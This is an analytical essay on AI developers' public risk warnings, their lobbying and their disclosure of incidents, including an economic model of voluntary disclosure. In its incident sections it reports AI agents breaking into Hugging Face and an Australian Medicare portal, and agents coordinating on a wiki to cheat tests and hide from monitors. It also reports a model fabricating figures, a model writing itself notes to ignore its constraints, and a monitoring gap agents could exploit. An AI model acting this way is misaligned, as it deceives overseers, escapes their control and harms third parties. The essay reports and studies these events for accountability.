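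On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. It would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*, 2026). The same day Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026).

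### Advertising, distraction and capture

Some critics think the warnings are advertising, because a product that sounds powerful enough to threaten humanity also sounds capable of business tasks such as accounting. Quartz read Amodei's January essay as partly a "positioning statement". Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, notes that some readers saw the September essay as a marketing ploy ahead of Anthropic's share sale.

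One warning did promote products that AI developers sell. In August, dozens of technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that AI-driven cyberattacks would soon threaten hospitals and water plants. They asked governments to fund cyber defence and give such institutions access to "capable defensive AI", according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants*. The campaign group Public Citizen replied that companies that had fought regulation now wanted public help with a danger they had created.

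Share prices are weak and mixed evidence. Technology shares fell after the September essay, but Anthropic's rose about 8% on the morning of 30 November, the day it announced the training delay. A company that only wanted to look powerful would not need to ask for a law that let the government ban its product.

Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, a European group that scrutinises automated decision-making, thinks the warnings are a distraction. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) contrasts AI companies with the cigarette executives who met at the Plaza Hotel in 1953. The cigarette companies asked for more evidence of present harm, while AI companies direct attention to future harm. He recalls that in early 2023, European politicians negotiating the AI Act were worried about discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information. That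 March, Musk and others called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of the executives who signed the call observed it. In September, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the extinction warning and moments later praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. Within months she was pushing to weaken the AI Act.

This sequence fits a deliberate distraction, but Kayser-Bril has no document that shows one. He thinks it more likely that executives noticed how well the story worked than that they planned it together. Altman and Amodei also can't be accused of breaking the moratorium, because neither had signed the call for it. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates present uses such as hiring and adds duties for general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", so fear of catastrophe gave frontier developers more rules to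 follow in Europe. By 2026 Amodei was warning about an attack that had already happened, which is a further problem for the distraction theory.

Other critics, like David Sacks, suspect regulatory capture. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, argued that companies with large legal teams would write the rules and "close the club behind them", according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Le Pogam has his own interest in light regulation, but parts of Amodei's plan resemble what he fears. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that Amodei wants a US government exemption from competition law so that rivals can discuss limits. Amodei also wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Karpf points out in *Who Should Pace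 the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei wrote this. A joint slowdown would help it stay ahead. In most industries, regulators would treat the leading companies as a cartel if they agreed to improve their products more slowly.

The rest of the plan fits capture less well. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. He says American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that had just moved ahead could lose much of its lead during the wait. In his second essay he also opposed a federal law that would stop states from going further, and said that obeying AI rules should not protect a company from lawsuits (Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). A company seeking capture would normally want a single lenient law and protection from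 lawsuits.

Anthropic may ask for milder measures in private. In October somebody leaked a draft bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress. In *AI #191*, Mowshowitz describes it as similar to but weaker than another proposal, the FRONTIER Act.

### Scott Alexander's reply

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander calls all three explanations "clearly false". He argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb".

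On outside experts, Alexander cites a 2024 survey in which over half of 1,580 AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or something comparable. He also names Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three scientists known as the "godfathers" of AI. The third, Yann LeCun, runs a $3 billion AI company and says he is not worried. Alexander overstates Hinton's independence, since Hinton worked at Google until 2023, but Hinton left to speak freely.

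This is good evidence that the companies did not invent the danger, but weaker evidence about why they talk about it. A burglar alarm salesman can quote accurate crime figures just to make a sale. Alexander also claims that company employees are no more likely than outsiders to warn of the danger, but showing this would require comparing the two groups, and he mostly lists names.

His evidence about the leaders' past is stronger. In October 2013 Amodei, who then had no job in technology, took part in a debate about the risk of superintelligence, of which a 62-page transcript survives. Anthropic did not yet exist, so he could not have been promoting its shares. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he told a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety, and hoped they could be made to cooperate. He also hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI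 laboratories to prevent such a race. Hedley recalled that Brockman kept returning to the questions "How do we raise more money? How do we win?"

Altman's record is less consistent. In February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In September 2024, while OpenAI was opposing SB 1047, he published an essay about AI's future in which the only specific drawback he mentioned was disruption to jobs. He may have become more hopeful as the technology developed, but his early warnings don't rule out the possibility that business interests affected how often he repeated them. Brockman's position is even harder to interpret. He helped fund the super PAC network that campaigned against Alex Bores and later called for limits on superintelligence.

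Finally, Alexander argues that warnings would be a foolish way to make money because they invite regulation, help people suing the company and lead employees to resign. The heads of Nvidia and Meta, who would also profit if AI looked powerful, have mostly dismissed the risk of extinction. Mowshowitz, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, adds that AI companies discourage their staff from discussing the subject, which makes no sense if they want publicity for it.

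But a company can want publicity only for the version its chief executive has approved. Warning of danger may also be sensible for the leading developer, even if it would be foolish for a chip supplier, because the leader could gain from a rule that freezes the race. Alexander's evidence makes it unlikely that the companies made up the danger or that Amodei is pretending to believe in it. Sincere people could still choose the timing of their warnings, and the remedies they propose, with their companies in mind.

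### Admitting a fault in one's own product

A general warning is about AI as a whole, usually in the future, while a product-specific admission is about a named system the company has built. Such an admission harms the company most when customers are already using the system. A cigarette maker could have given a general warning by saying that some future cigarette, perhaps a competitor's, might be deadly. It would have lost few sales, and smokers' families could not have used the statement against it in court.

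In Anthropic's second essay on pacing, Amodei warned in general terms that AI that builds its own successors could accelerate out of control, but he denied that the training delay was due to any safety or security incident, or even to "a credible concern" that one had occurred. The denial may well be true. Anthropic did say that the extra time had helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, but outsiders can't tell whether that number is alarming without knowing how serious the issues were.

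In June, Amodei asked for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. That same month, officials restricted two of Anthropic's models, and the company disputed the evidence. These positions were partly consistent, because his proposal required a third-party assessment and protection against arbitrary decisions, whereas the officials gave Anthropic only a verbal account of the flaw. Still, he contested the danger when it concerned a model Anthropic was selling, after readily accepting it in a policy essay.

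OpenAI has also disputed a claim that its product caused harm. In 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT sued the company. OpenAI responded in court that the boy had misused ChatGPT and that the chatbot had repeatedly urged him to seek help. OpenAI's chief executive had signed a warning about the risk of human extinction from AI two years earlier, but this did not commit the company to accepting responsibility for the boy's death. Any defendant is entitled to contest a claim, and the cause of a suicide is hard to establish.

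Kayser-Bril gives a similar example from social media. In a trial in early 2026 over whether their services were addictive, experts for Meta and YouTube argued that the evidence was too weak to blame the products, which is close to what tobacco companies said.

Developers have sometimes made both kinds of statement:

- Amodei's January essay disclosed that Claude had resorted to blackmail and deception in tests, according to Komosion, a consultancy's website.
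- In August OpenAI said it was slowing the development and release of new models because of concerns about security and alignment (Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs*).
- In September Amodei acknowledged that incidents like the Hugging Face attack, though less severe, had happened at Anthropic. He blamed them partly on the company's failure to filter out faulty training exercises.
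- OpenAI paused most work with its most capable models that month after an internal model got round its safeguards and reached the internet, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. It said the pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage.

These are real admissions, and the cigarette companies made none like them in the 1950s. But most of them are about tests or unreleased models, so they gave customers little reason to stop using what they had already bought. One exception came in July, when Anthropic disclosed that Mythos 5, which it was supplying to customers at the time, and two other models had broken into real organisations' systems during badly configured tests. Those organisations, though, could have discovered the break-ins themselves. An admission is most convincing when a developer reports a serious fault that nobody outside would otherwise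 have found in a model it is selling.

### Warning people and building anyway

An executive can sincerely believe both that AI might kill everyone and that his own company makes this less likely, so continuing to build it doesn't prove that he is insincere, though many people conclude that it does. Suppose Amodei thinks the chance of catastrophe is 20% if Anthropic closes and 18% if it stays, because it develops better safeguards and rivals copy them. He should then keep going, even though he thinks the danger is terrible. He should stop if Anthropic's presence instead makes everyone hurry and raises the chance to 22%.

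Nobody can measure whether one company's participation raises or lowers the risk from AI by two percentage points, and the people estimating that effect own shares in the company. Motivated belief can therefore influence a developer's judgment of whether the world is safer with his company in the race, even if he fully accepts the evidence of danger.

Amodei argues that Anthropic's example leads its rivals to act more responsibly. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he tells them to say so to the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then take more interest in the practice. OpenAI promised to admit outside evaluators soon after Anthropic made the same promise, which is some evidence for his view. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's progress also drives its rivals to race towards superintelligence, and that its example is still far from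 good enough.

Alexander and Mowshowitz also disagree about whether a worried company should stop alone. Alexander worries that if careful companies and employees leave the field and no worldwide pause follows, fewer people who care about safety will be building the most powerful systems. In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz says that anyone building something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue. He also thinks resignations have clearly alerted the public.

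Sacrifices are better evidence of what a company believes than essays are. Anthropic's 14-day wait is about a sixth to a quarter of the period Amodei wants the law to require. The Straits Times links the difference to pressure from investors, but a company could also support a long wait for everyone and accept only a short one alone because it feared that less careful rivals would overtake it. That fear was reasonable, since Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic has also moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security work, and is moving more than 100 others. Smaller research projects continue and will make up for some of the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic is therefore making some sacrifice for its beliefs, but less than its chief executive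 thinks the danger deserves.

### What the companies lobbied for

In September Amodei said that the industry had deceived people for too long by hiding AI's risks, according to Minval.az, an Azerbaijani news site. This is too harsh a description of what the frontier developers' leaders said in public, since three of them had signed the extinction statement in 2023. It describes their dealings with legislators more accurately. Belshaw's *AIs and alignment with human values* quotes a critic who accuses OpenAI of lobbying for less regulation while publicly asking for more.

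| Company | Public warnings | Position on laws |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Altman signed the 2023 statement and asked the Senate for licensing. In 2026 he backed pacing. | Opposed SB 1047 in 2024, did not endorse SB 53 in 2025 and supported California's new laws in 2026 |
| Anthropic | Amodei signed the 2023 statement and called for a slowdown in 2026. | Gave SB 1047 qualified approval after amendments, supported SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and opposed a federal ban on state AI laws |
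| Google DeepMind | Hassabis signed the 2023 statement and backed pacing in 2026. | Its parent company, Google, opposed SB 1047 |

Amodei has explained that Anthropic asked only for transparency in those years because it expected serious dangers but did not know what form they would take. The company feared that early laws would impose useless paperwork and miss the real problem. It expected that better information would let lawmakers write precise rules later. This reasoning is consistent with Anthropic's support for SB 53. It does not excuse OpenAI and Google, which opposed a bill with many of the same disclosure requirements despite their own general warnings about AI.

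### How far the comparison with tobacco holds

The tobacco comparison fails on public denial and industry unity. Cigarette companies told smokers for more than forty years that nobody had proved any harm, while the leading AI developers have helped persuade the public that AI could be catastrophic. Cigarette companies also agreed not to advertise one brand as safer than another, whereas Anthropic tries to win employees and customers by being more careful than its rivals.

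But competition over safety can mislead people. Many worried smokers switched to filtered or low-tar brands instead of quitting. A developer known for caution could reassure customers and legislators in the same way, even if its safeguards were inadequate for the systems it was building.

Despite their warnings, AI developers still resemble the cigarette companies in three ways. They hold most of the evidence about their own products, have reason to contest it when sales or legal liability are at stake, and have opposed laws that would have made them disclose more. Their general warnings have made it easier for people to agree that AI is dangerous, but a regulator deciding whether to withdraw a model from sale still needs the developer's test results for that model.

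## What pushes developers to disclose danger

A regulator may be able to get a developer's test results without a leak or a subpoena, because a company that withholds them can look as if it has something to hide. Economists have worked out when that suspicion is strong enough to make companies publish. Laws, lawsuits, customers and journalists add to the pressure, and a series of incidents in 2026 tested whether this pressure works.

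### Why silence can look like bad news

Suppose every developer tests its model and buyers know this. Each test gives a safety score from 0 to 1, and every score is equally likely. A developer may publish its score or withhold it, but it can't publish a false one. Buyers pay more for a model they expect to be safer.

If no company published its score, buyers would assume that each model had the average score, 0.5. Every company with a higher score would then gain by publishing. Buyers would then know that the remaining companies had scored below 0.5, and would expect them to average 0.25. Companies between 0.25 and 0.5 would now gain by publishing, which would lower expectations of the rest to 0.125. This would continue until every company had a reason to publish, except one with the worst possible score. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom set out versions of this argument in 1981, and economists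 call the process unravelling.

The argument fails when buyers can't tell whether a silent company has any results. Ronald Dye, an accounting researcher, modelled this case in 1985. A company with a bad score can stay silent, and buyers can't distinguish it from companies that have nothing to publish.

Let q be the share of companies that hold results, and t the score at which a company does equally well by publishing or keeping quiet. The silent companies are those without results, whose average score is 0.5, and those with results below t, whose average is t/2. Buyers expect a silent company to have the average score of the whole group, so

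t = [(1 − q) × 0.5 + q × t × t/2] / [(1 − q) + q × t]

which simplifies to

t = √(1 − q) / (1 + √(1 − q))

If half of all companies have results, t, the score below which a company stays quiet, is about 0.41. Out of 100 companies, 50 have no results and about 21 are hiding scores that average 0.21. Together these 71 companies average 0.41, so a company that scored 0.3 looks better if it stays quiet.

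| Companies that hold results | Scores they keep secret | Companies hiding a score, out of 100 | Share of silent companies that are hiding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Below 0.41 | 21 | 29% |
| 90% | Below 0.24 | 22 | 68% |
| 99% | Below 0.09 | 9 | 90% |
| 100% | None | 0 | – |

Mandatory testing shrinks the range of results that a company can hide. But raising the share of companies with results from 50% to 90% hardly changes the number that hide one, because more companies then have a result to hide. A testing law that exempted a tenth of companies would still let many others hide their results by passing as exempt, unless buyers could see which companies were exempt.

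Frontier developers fall between the two models. Everyone knows they test their systems, but outsiders don't know whether a particular test went badly or whether anybody searched the logs for a given kind of misbehaviour. A developer also has thousands of results rather than one score, so it can publish many and leave one out without appearing silent.

Two assumptions of Dye's model are also doubtful for AI. In the model, chance determines which companies have results, but a real developer can decide how hard to look. The model's buyers care about the danger, whereas a business that wants a coding assistant may not mind much that an earlier version broke into a stranger's website during training.

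### What developers must report

A legal duty to report removes a developer's choice about whether to disclose an incident, but only if the law covers that incident. California's SB 53 sets a 15-day deadline for most reports. It covers loss of control over a model only if someone is killed or injured, and a model's deception of its developer to get round controls only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours, but it takes effect on 1 January 2027, too late for any of the 2026 incidents.

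In one of those incidents, OpenAI's agents used a nearly abandoned German-language wiki as a message board for about two months in 2026. They made more than 15,000 edits, sharing tips on how to cheat in tests and hide from human monitors. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that no US law required OpenAI to disclose the incident. Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, wants legislators to extend the existing laws to cover such events.

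European rules are broader. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. OpenAI has signed a code of practice that sets a deadline of five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The deadline for the most severe incidents is two days.

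These reports go to officials, not the public. The Commission confirmed that OpenAI had reported the wiki incident but would not say when, so outsiders cannot check whether the company reported on time. The deadlines also start only when a developer becomes aware of an incident, so a company that monitors its agents poorly has longer to report.

After the wiki story, OpenAI said that neither it nor the AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. It did have some standards to follow, and in May OpenAI (2026) had published a framework explaining how its safety practices matched California's law and the EU code. Its complaint was still partly fair, because messages on a dormant wiki were neither an obvious security breach nor a serious harm. But the messages were useful evidence, because agents in the Hugging Face attack also used an improvised message board to coordinate cheating.

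### Lawsuits and official inquiries

The prospect of a lawsuit can discourage a company from disclosing a danger, because an admission can become evidence against it. But the company may pay much more if it conceals the danger and documents later reveal it, and destroying those documents once it expects a lawsuit can bring separate penalties.

In a letter dated 3 August, fifteen Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI that it might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws when its agents attacked Hugging Face (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They told it to preserve records of that attack, any earlier break-ins by its models, and any staff complaints about safeguards. They also demanded that it protect whistleblowers and stop testing its models' advanced hacking abilities until it could do so safely.

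OpenAI now had to assume that prosecutors might one day read its internal messages about other incidents. The letter made it riskier to conceal an incident permanently, but it did not require OpenAI to disclose one promptly, and another month passed before the public heard about the wiki.

Questions from legislators had a similar weakness. After the Hugging Face attack, two Democratic members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, asked OpenAI whether it knew of any similar cases. Ryan says the company refused to answer. In Dye's terms, they could not tell from a refusal, however suspicious, whether OpenAI was hiding an incident, hadn't finished looking or objected to the question. Ryan promised hearings if Democrats won the House, which they did in November. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer-protection law, can compel companies to hand over documents. In September one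 of its officials confirmed to Reuters that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers.

An Australian parliamentary inquiry got clearer answers in October when it asked Anthropic whether its models had broken into Australian government websites, as OpenAI's had. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, replied, "We haven't found anything like this and we have looked", according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. He said the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts. His answer is more informative than silence because Anthropic can no longer claim it didn't look, and it would be badly embarrassed if the answer proved false.

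### Customers, recruits and insurers

Business customers can demand to know about incidents that might affect them. OpenAI did this on 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked. As a Hugging Face customer, OpenAI wanted to know whether the intruder had reached its data, and it did not yet know that its own agents had carried out the attack.

Customers who can leave at short notice have considerable leverage over a developer. But they mainly need to know about faults in the products they use, and the developer can tell them privately under a confidentiality agreement. Insurers have similar leverage because they can ask about past incidents before covering a company and may refuse to pay a claim if the company hid one. The company's answers are also private, and published accounts of the 2026 incidents don't credit an insurer with revealing any of them.

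The need to recruit and keep staff gives developers a more direct reason to disclose danger publicly. A developer that wants to hire researchers who are worried about AI gains from a reputation for candour, and staff who feel misled may leave or talk to reporters. Unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters that they had known about the wiki for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

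### Who spoke first in 2026

| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | When the public knew | Who told the public first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face | 8–13 July | 20 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI's use of the German wiki | About two months, into June | Some weeks before September, according to Reuters | 4 September | Reuters |
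| OpenAI's breach of an Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | Late September | Australia's prime minister |
| Six other cases of misalignment at OpenAI | October 2025 onwards | Dates include 25 May, 9 July and 9 August | 16 September | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's three breaches | From April | By 30 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Meta | Months before it reported | Not stated | By mid-September | Unclear |
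| Google | No incident listed | – | – | – |

The last two rows are based on *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* in The Indian Express, which lists Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI among companies that reported incidents months afterwards. Google's absence from that list could mean that its agents behaved well, that it hadn't searched its logs as thoroughly as OpenAI had, or that it kept something secret.

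OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack a day after finding the evidence, but it had taken longer to notice the attack. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI later conceded that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* recounts that Hugging Face had already stopped the attack, announced it and reported it to law enforcement before OpenAI admitted its role. OpenAI had a strong reason to disclose its role quickly, since investigators might well have identified it anyway.

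OpenAI also disclosed less detail at first than its victim, Hugging Face, a contrast Forlini (2026) drew in the headline *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. OpenAI published its 37-page account on 26 August, four weeks after Hugging Face's, and left out the instructions it had given the agents. Some detail might have helped attackers, but Fortune (2026) reported that executives at other AI companies had asked for more.

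The Medicare breach is harder to judge. An unreleased OpenAI model asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics website belonging to Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, nearly eight weeks after it happened. OpenAI waited another four weeks before telling the agency that runs Medicare, and then used an email address meant for tip-offs from the public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* takes these dates from almost 100 pages of messages that the government released at a senator's request. The agency found no evidence that anyone's personal records had been exposed.

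Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to the parliamentary inquiry and said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting the agency. Early reporting is difficult because first accounts can be wrong. In July OpenAI (2026) said its models had attacked Hugging Face to find the solutions to a test. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI risk, later concluded that the models could already produce the answers and mainly wanted to learn how to fool the automated scorer. But the mistake about motive did little harm, and Hugging Face was still better off knowing who had attacked it.

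Kwon also agreed that the Medicare breach might have gone undiscovered without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI deserves some credit for reporting a fault it could probably have kept secret. But it told the agency rather than the public, and it found the breach during a review that began after the Hugging Face attack.

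The victim wanted to keep the breach quiet as well. On 18 September, the Australian agency's head of information security said he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything without the agency's consent. Ministerial staff worried that the company might announce the breach before the government was ready. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public later that month. Pressure from a victim can delay disclosure, especially when the victim expects criticism for weak security.

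Anthropic announced its own breaches nine days after OpenAI's admission. Matt Warren, a cybersecurity researcher, said in RMIT University's *Anthropic’s Claude hacks outside companies* (2026) that both developers could have contacted the affected companies privately instead. He also warned that criminals would learn from the announcements what the models could do. Still, it was a good time for Anthropic to disclose, because a second developer's admission attracts less blame than the first and reporters were now looking for similar cases.

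OpenAI started reporting faster after the criticism. Kwon told the inquiry in October that the company had alerted the government of New South Wales to another break-in within 48 hours. By then it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. It also said it would welcome a law requiring such reports. A company that has already faced the consequences of its own disclosures has little to lose from a law that requires its rivals to disclose too.

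### What disclosure cost OpenAI

After the attack, OpenAI also took steps that delayed its work and cost it money. In July it tightened controls on its research systems "at the cost of research velocity". In August it paused some training for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. It stopped training its most capable models again in September, after one of them reached the internet.

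These pauses were short, and all of them had ended well before December. The September pause lasted 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after having teams of agents look for ways out of its restricted systems and fixing the flaws they found. It announced this on 23 October (The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)). For the three weeks in between, outsiders could easily have believed that training was still paused.

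OpenAI made a larger commercial sacrifice when it cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had failed internal safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*. No outside victim could have exposed those results, so the cancellation is some of the best evidence that a bad test can change a developer's plans and become public. But no customer was using the model yet, and OpenAI could still release a repaired version later.

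Searching for past incidents is expensive too. In the autumn OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day on having its models review old records, using about 7,000 specialised chips. At that rate, a year of searching would cost roughly $180 million. The search matters because, in Dye's model, a company that is known to have looked can no longer pass as one with nothing to report. For a company that only wanted to appear open, it would have been cheaper to publish an apology and leave the old records alone.

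### What selective disclosure would look like

A developer could publish accurate and embarrassing reports and still withhold its more serious incidents. OpenAI released six reports on 16 September, together with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. In one case, a model failed to find some earnings figures and invented them. In another, a model wrote instructions in its own notes to disregard its usual constraints. According to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, OpenAI had known about at least three of the six cases since 25 May, almost four months before it published them.

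OpenAI said the delay arose because it had often waited until it could group several cases into one report, and it admitted that its disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. A company trying to pick a convenient moment might give the same explanation.

OpenAI's six reports did not include the Medicare breach. OpenAI had known about it for at least five weeks and had emailed the Australian agency six days earlier. It had a good reason to wait, because the agency had taken the website offline only a day before and was still checking its logs. But someone reading the reports that day could not have guessed that a breach of a government website was missing. OpenAI did warn readers that the reports were not a complete account and did not reflect the full range or severity of the incidents its framework covers,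 according to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*.

The framework leaves OpenAI a lot of discretion. Any employee can ask for an investigation, but the company decides whether to publish. It aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* notes that complex cases, including some in which OpenAI may have to notify an outside party, have no fixed timetable. OpenAI could therefore take the longest to publish the most serious incidents.

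The table of 2026 incidents can't rule out selective disclosure, because it contains only incidents that became public. It includes companies that reported late but not those that never reported. Most of the dates on which a company learned of an incident also come from that company. Outsiders were the first to report the wiki incident and an intrusion into RubyGems, a library of software packages. OpenAI acknowledged the intrusion only afterwards. The company may have been hiding these cases, or it may not yet have understood them.

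Outside investigators can help only if they choose what to investigate. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine the period from 7 to 13 July and gave them only a few days at its offices. The review excluded a separate breach of OpenAI's own systems that continued after those dates. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, told Fortune that such terms made a truly independent investigation impossible. OpenAI was still unusually open about the week it selected. The investigators got about 1,300 records of agents' activity, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and published unflattering findings.

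A random sample of logs from all of a developer's agent runs would be a better test. Suppose evaluators found 20 incidents in the sample that were serious enough to publish under the company's own rules. If the developer had already published 15 of them, it was probably disclosing about three-quarters of such incidents. If it had published only two, its public reports would be a poor guide to what was happening inside the company. The sample would have to be very large to catch rare but grave cases, since OpenAI's own review covered billions of runs.

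It would also miss anything the logs did not record. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research reported finding several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

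## How much of the disagreement is honest uncertainty

Even if developers published every log and test result, people would still disagree about catastrophic AI risk, because no log records what a far more capable system would do. Honest uncertainty is the disagreement that would remain if nobody owned shares in an AI company, worked for one, feared losing a race with China or needed grants to study catastrophe. The rest of the present disagreement comes from people's stakes in the answer.

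### Disagreement without a stake

In 2009, before anyone was selling a frontier model, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked a panel of experts to consider whether people might lose control of AI. According to the conclusions quoted in *AI Risk Skepticism*, the panel doubted that AI systems would set off an "intelligence explosion" by designing ever better successors, or that people would lose control on a large scale. Other researchers were already worried, so experts disagreed before today's commercial interests existed. However, the panel's members still had careers in AI, and they were judging much weaker systems. Their doubts show that people can disagree honestly about the danger, but they don't establish that today's sceptics are doing so.

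Individual experts are also very unsure of their own forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of experts who regularly forecast AI progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in their answers to differences between experts and about half to each expert's own uncertainty.

Suppose one expert expects a milestone between 2030 and 2050 and another expects it between 2040 and 2060. If they agreed on a central date, each would still be uncertain by ten years in either direction. So even if incentives caused every difference between the panel's experts, which is very unlikely, about half of the variation would remain.

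This result concerns the speed of AI progress rather than the chance of catastrophe. The panel was divided about speed too. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert gave a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress, though one reader objected that this summary misreported the answers. The calculation also misses any bias that all the experts share, because a shared bias produces agreement. Research on lead had that problem during the decades when Kehoe's laboratory produced most of the data.

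### What a motive can tell us

How far we should trust someone's word depends on whether they have a stake in the answer. Suppose an independent evaluator declares 90% of safe models safe, but also 20% of dangerous ones. If a reader thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and the evaluator declares it safe, she should become 82% confident that it is. Now suppose a developer declares 98% of its safe models safe, but also 90% of its dangerous ones. The same verdict from the developer should raise her confidence only from 50% to 52%.

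Because the developer benefits from calling its model safe, its reassurance is almost no evidence of safety, but it isn't evidence of danger either. If the same developer admitted that the model was dangerous, an observer should become 83% confident that it was, because developers rarely say that about a safe model.

A reader needs to allow for a developer's motive only when she has to take the developer's word. If the developer publishes its method and another laboratory gets the same result, the motive no longer matters much. It also matters little when the reader can check an argument for herself. Martin Casado's point that GPT-2 turned out to be harmless is correct whether or not his firm invests in AI, and anyone can check whether it tells us much about newer models.

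Pointing out a motive also does little to show which opinions about AI are wrong, because almost any opinion has a possible motive behind it. *AI Risk Skepticism* suggests that wounded pride can lead people to dismiss the danger, since they may not want to believe that a machine could outperform them. On the other side, David Krueger, one of Casper's co-authors, warns that society is handing more and more power to AI. He also runs Evitable, a nonprofit that works on such risks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

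### People whose interests and views come apart

The table sorts some prominent people by whether strict limits on AI would cost them money and by what they think of the danger.

| | Thinks the catastrophic risk is serious | Doubts or dismisses it |
|---|---|---|
| Has money at stake | Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Neel Nanda (Google DeepMind) | Martin Casado (Andreessen Horowitz), Yann LeCun (runs an AI company) |
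| Has little commercial stake | Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton (left Google in 2023) | Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (Princeton researchers when they published *AI Snake Oil* in 2024), Heidy Khlaaf (AI Now Institute, formerly OpenAI) |

Commercial interest can't easily explain the views of Amodei and Nanda, or those of Narayanan, Kapoor and Khlaaf. All five may have other reasons to hold on to their opinions. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor are well known for a sceptical book, and Amodei's reputation rests partly on his warnings.

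The sceptics in the bottom row still think AI can cause harm. In Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*, Khlaaf warns that using AI models to operate nuclear facilities could cause catastrophic failures. Kapoor expects AI to give hackers a temporary advantage over defenders. But Khlaaf objects that people often discuss human extinction without quantifiable evidence. Casper and colleagues quote a similar objection from Narayanan and Kapoor, who call estimating the probability of such a risk "not meaningful" because there are no past data to check the estimates against.

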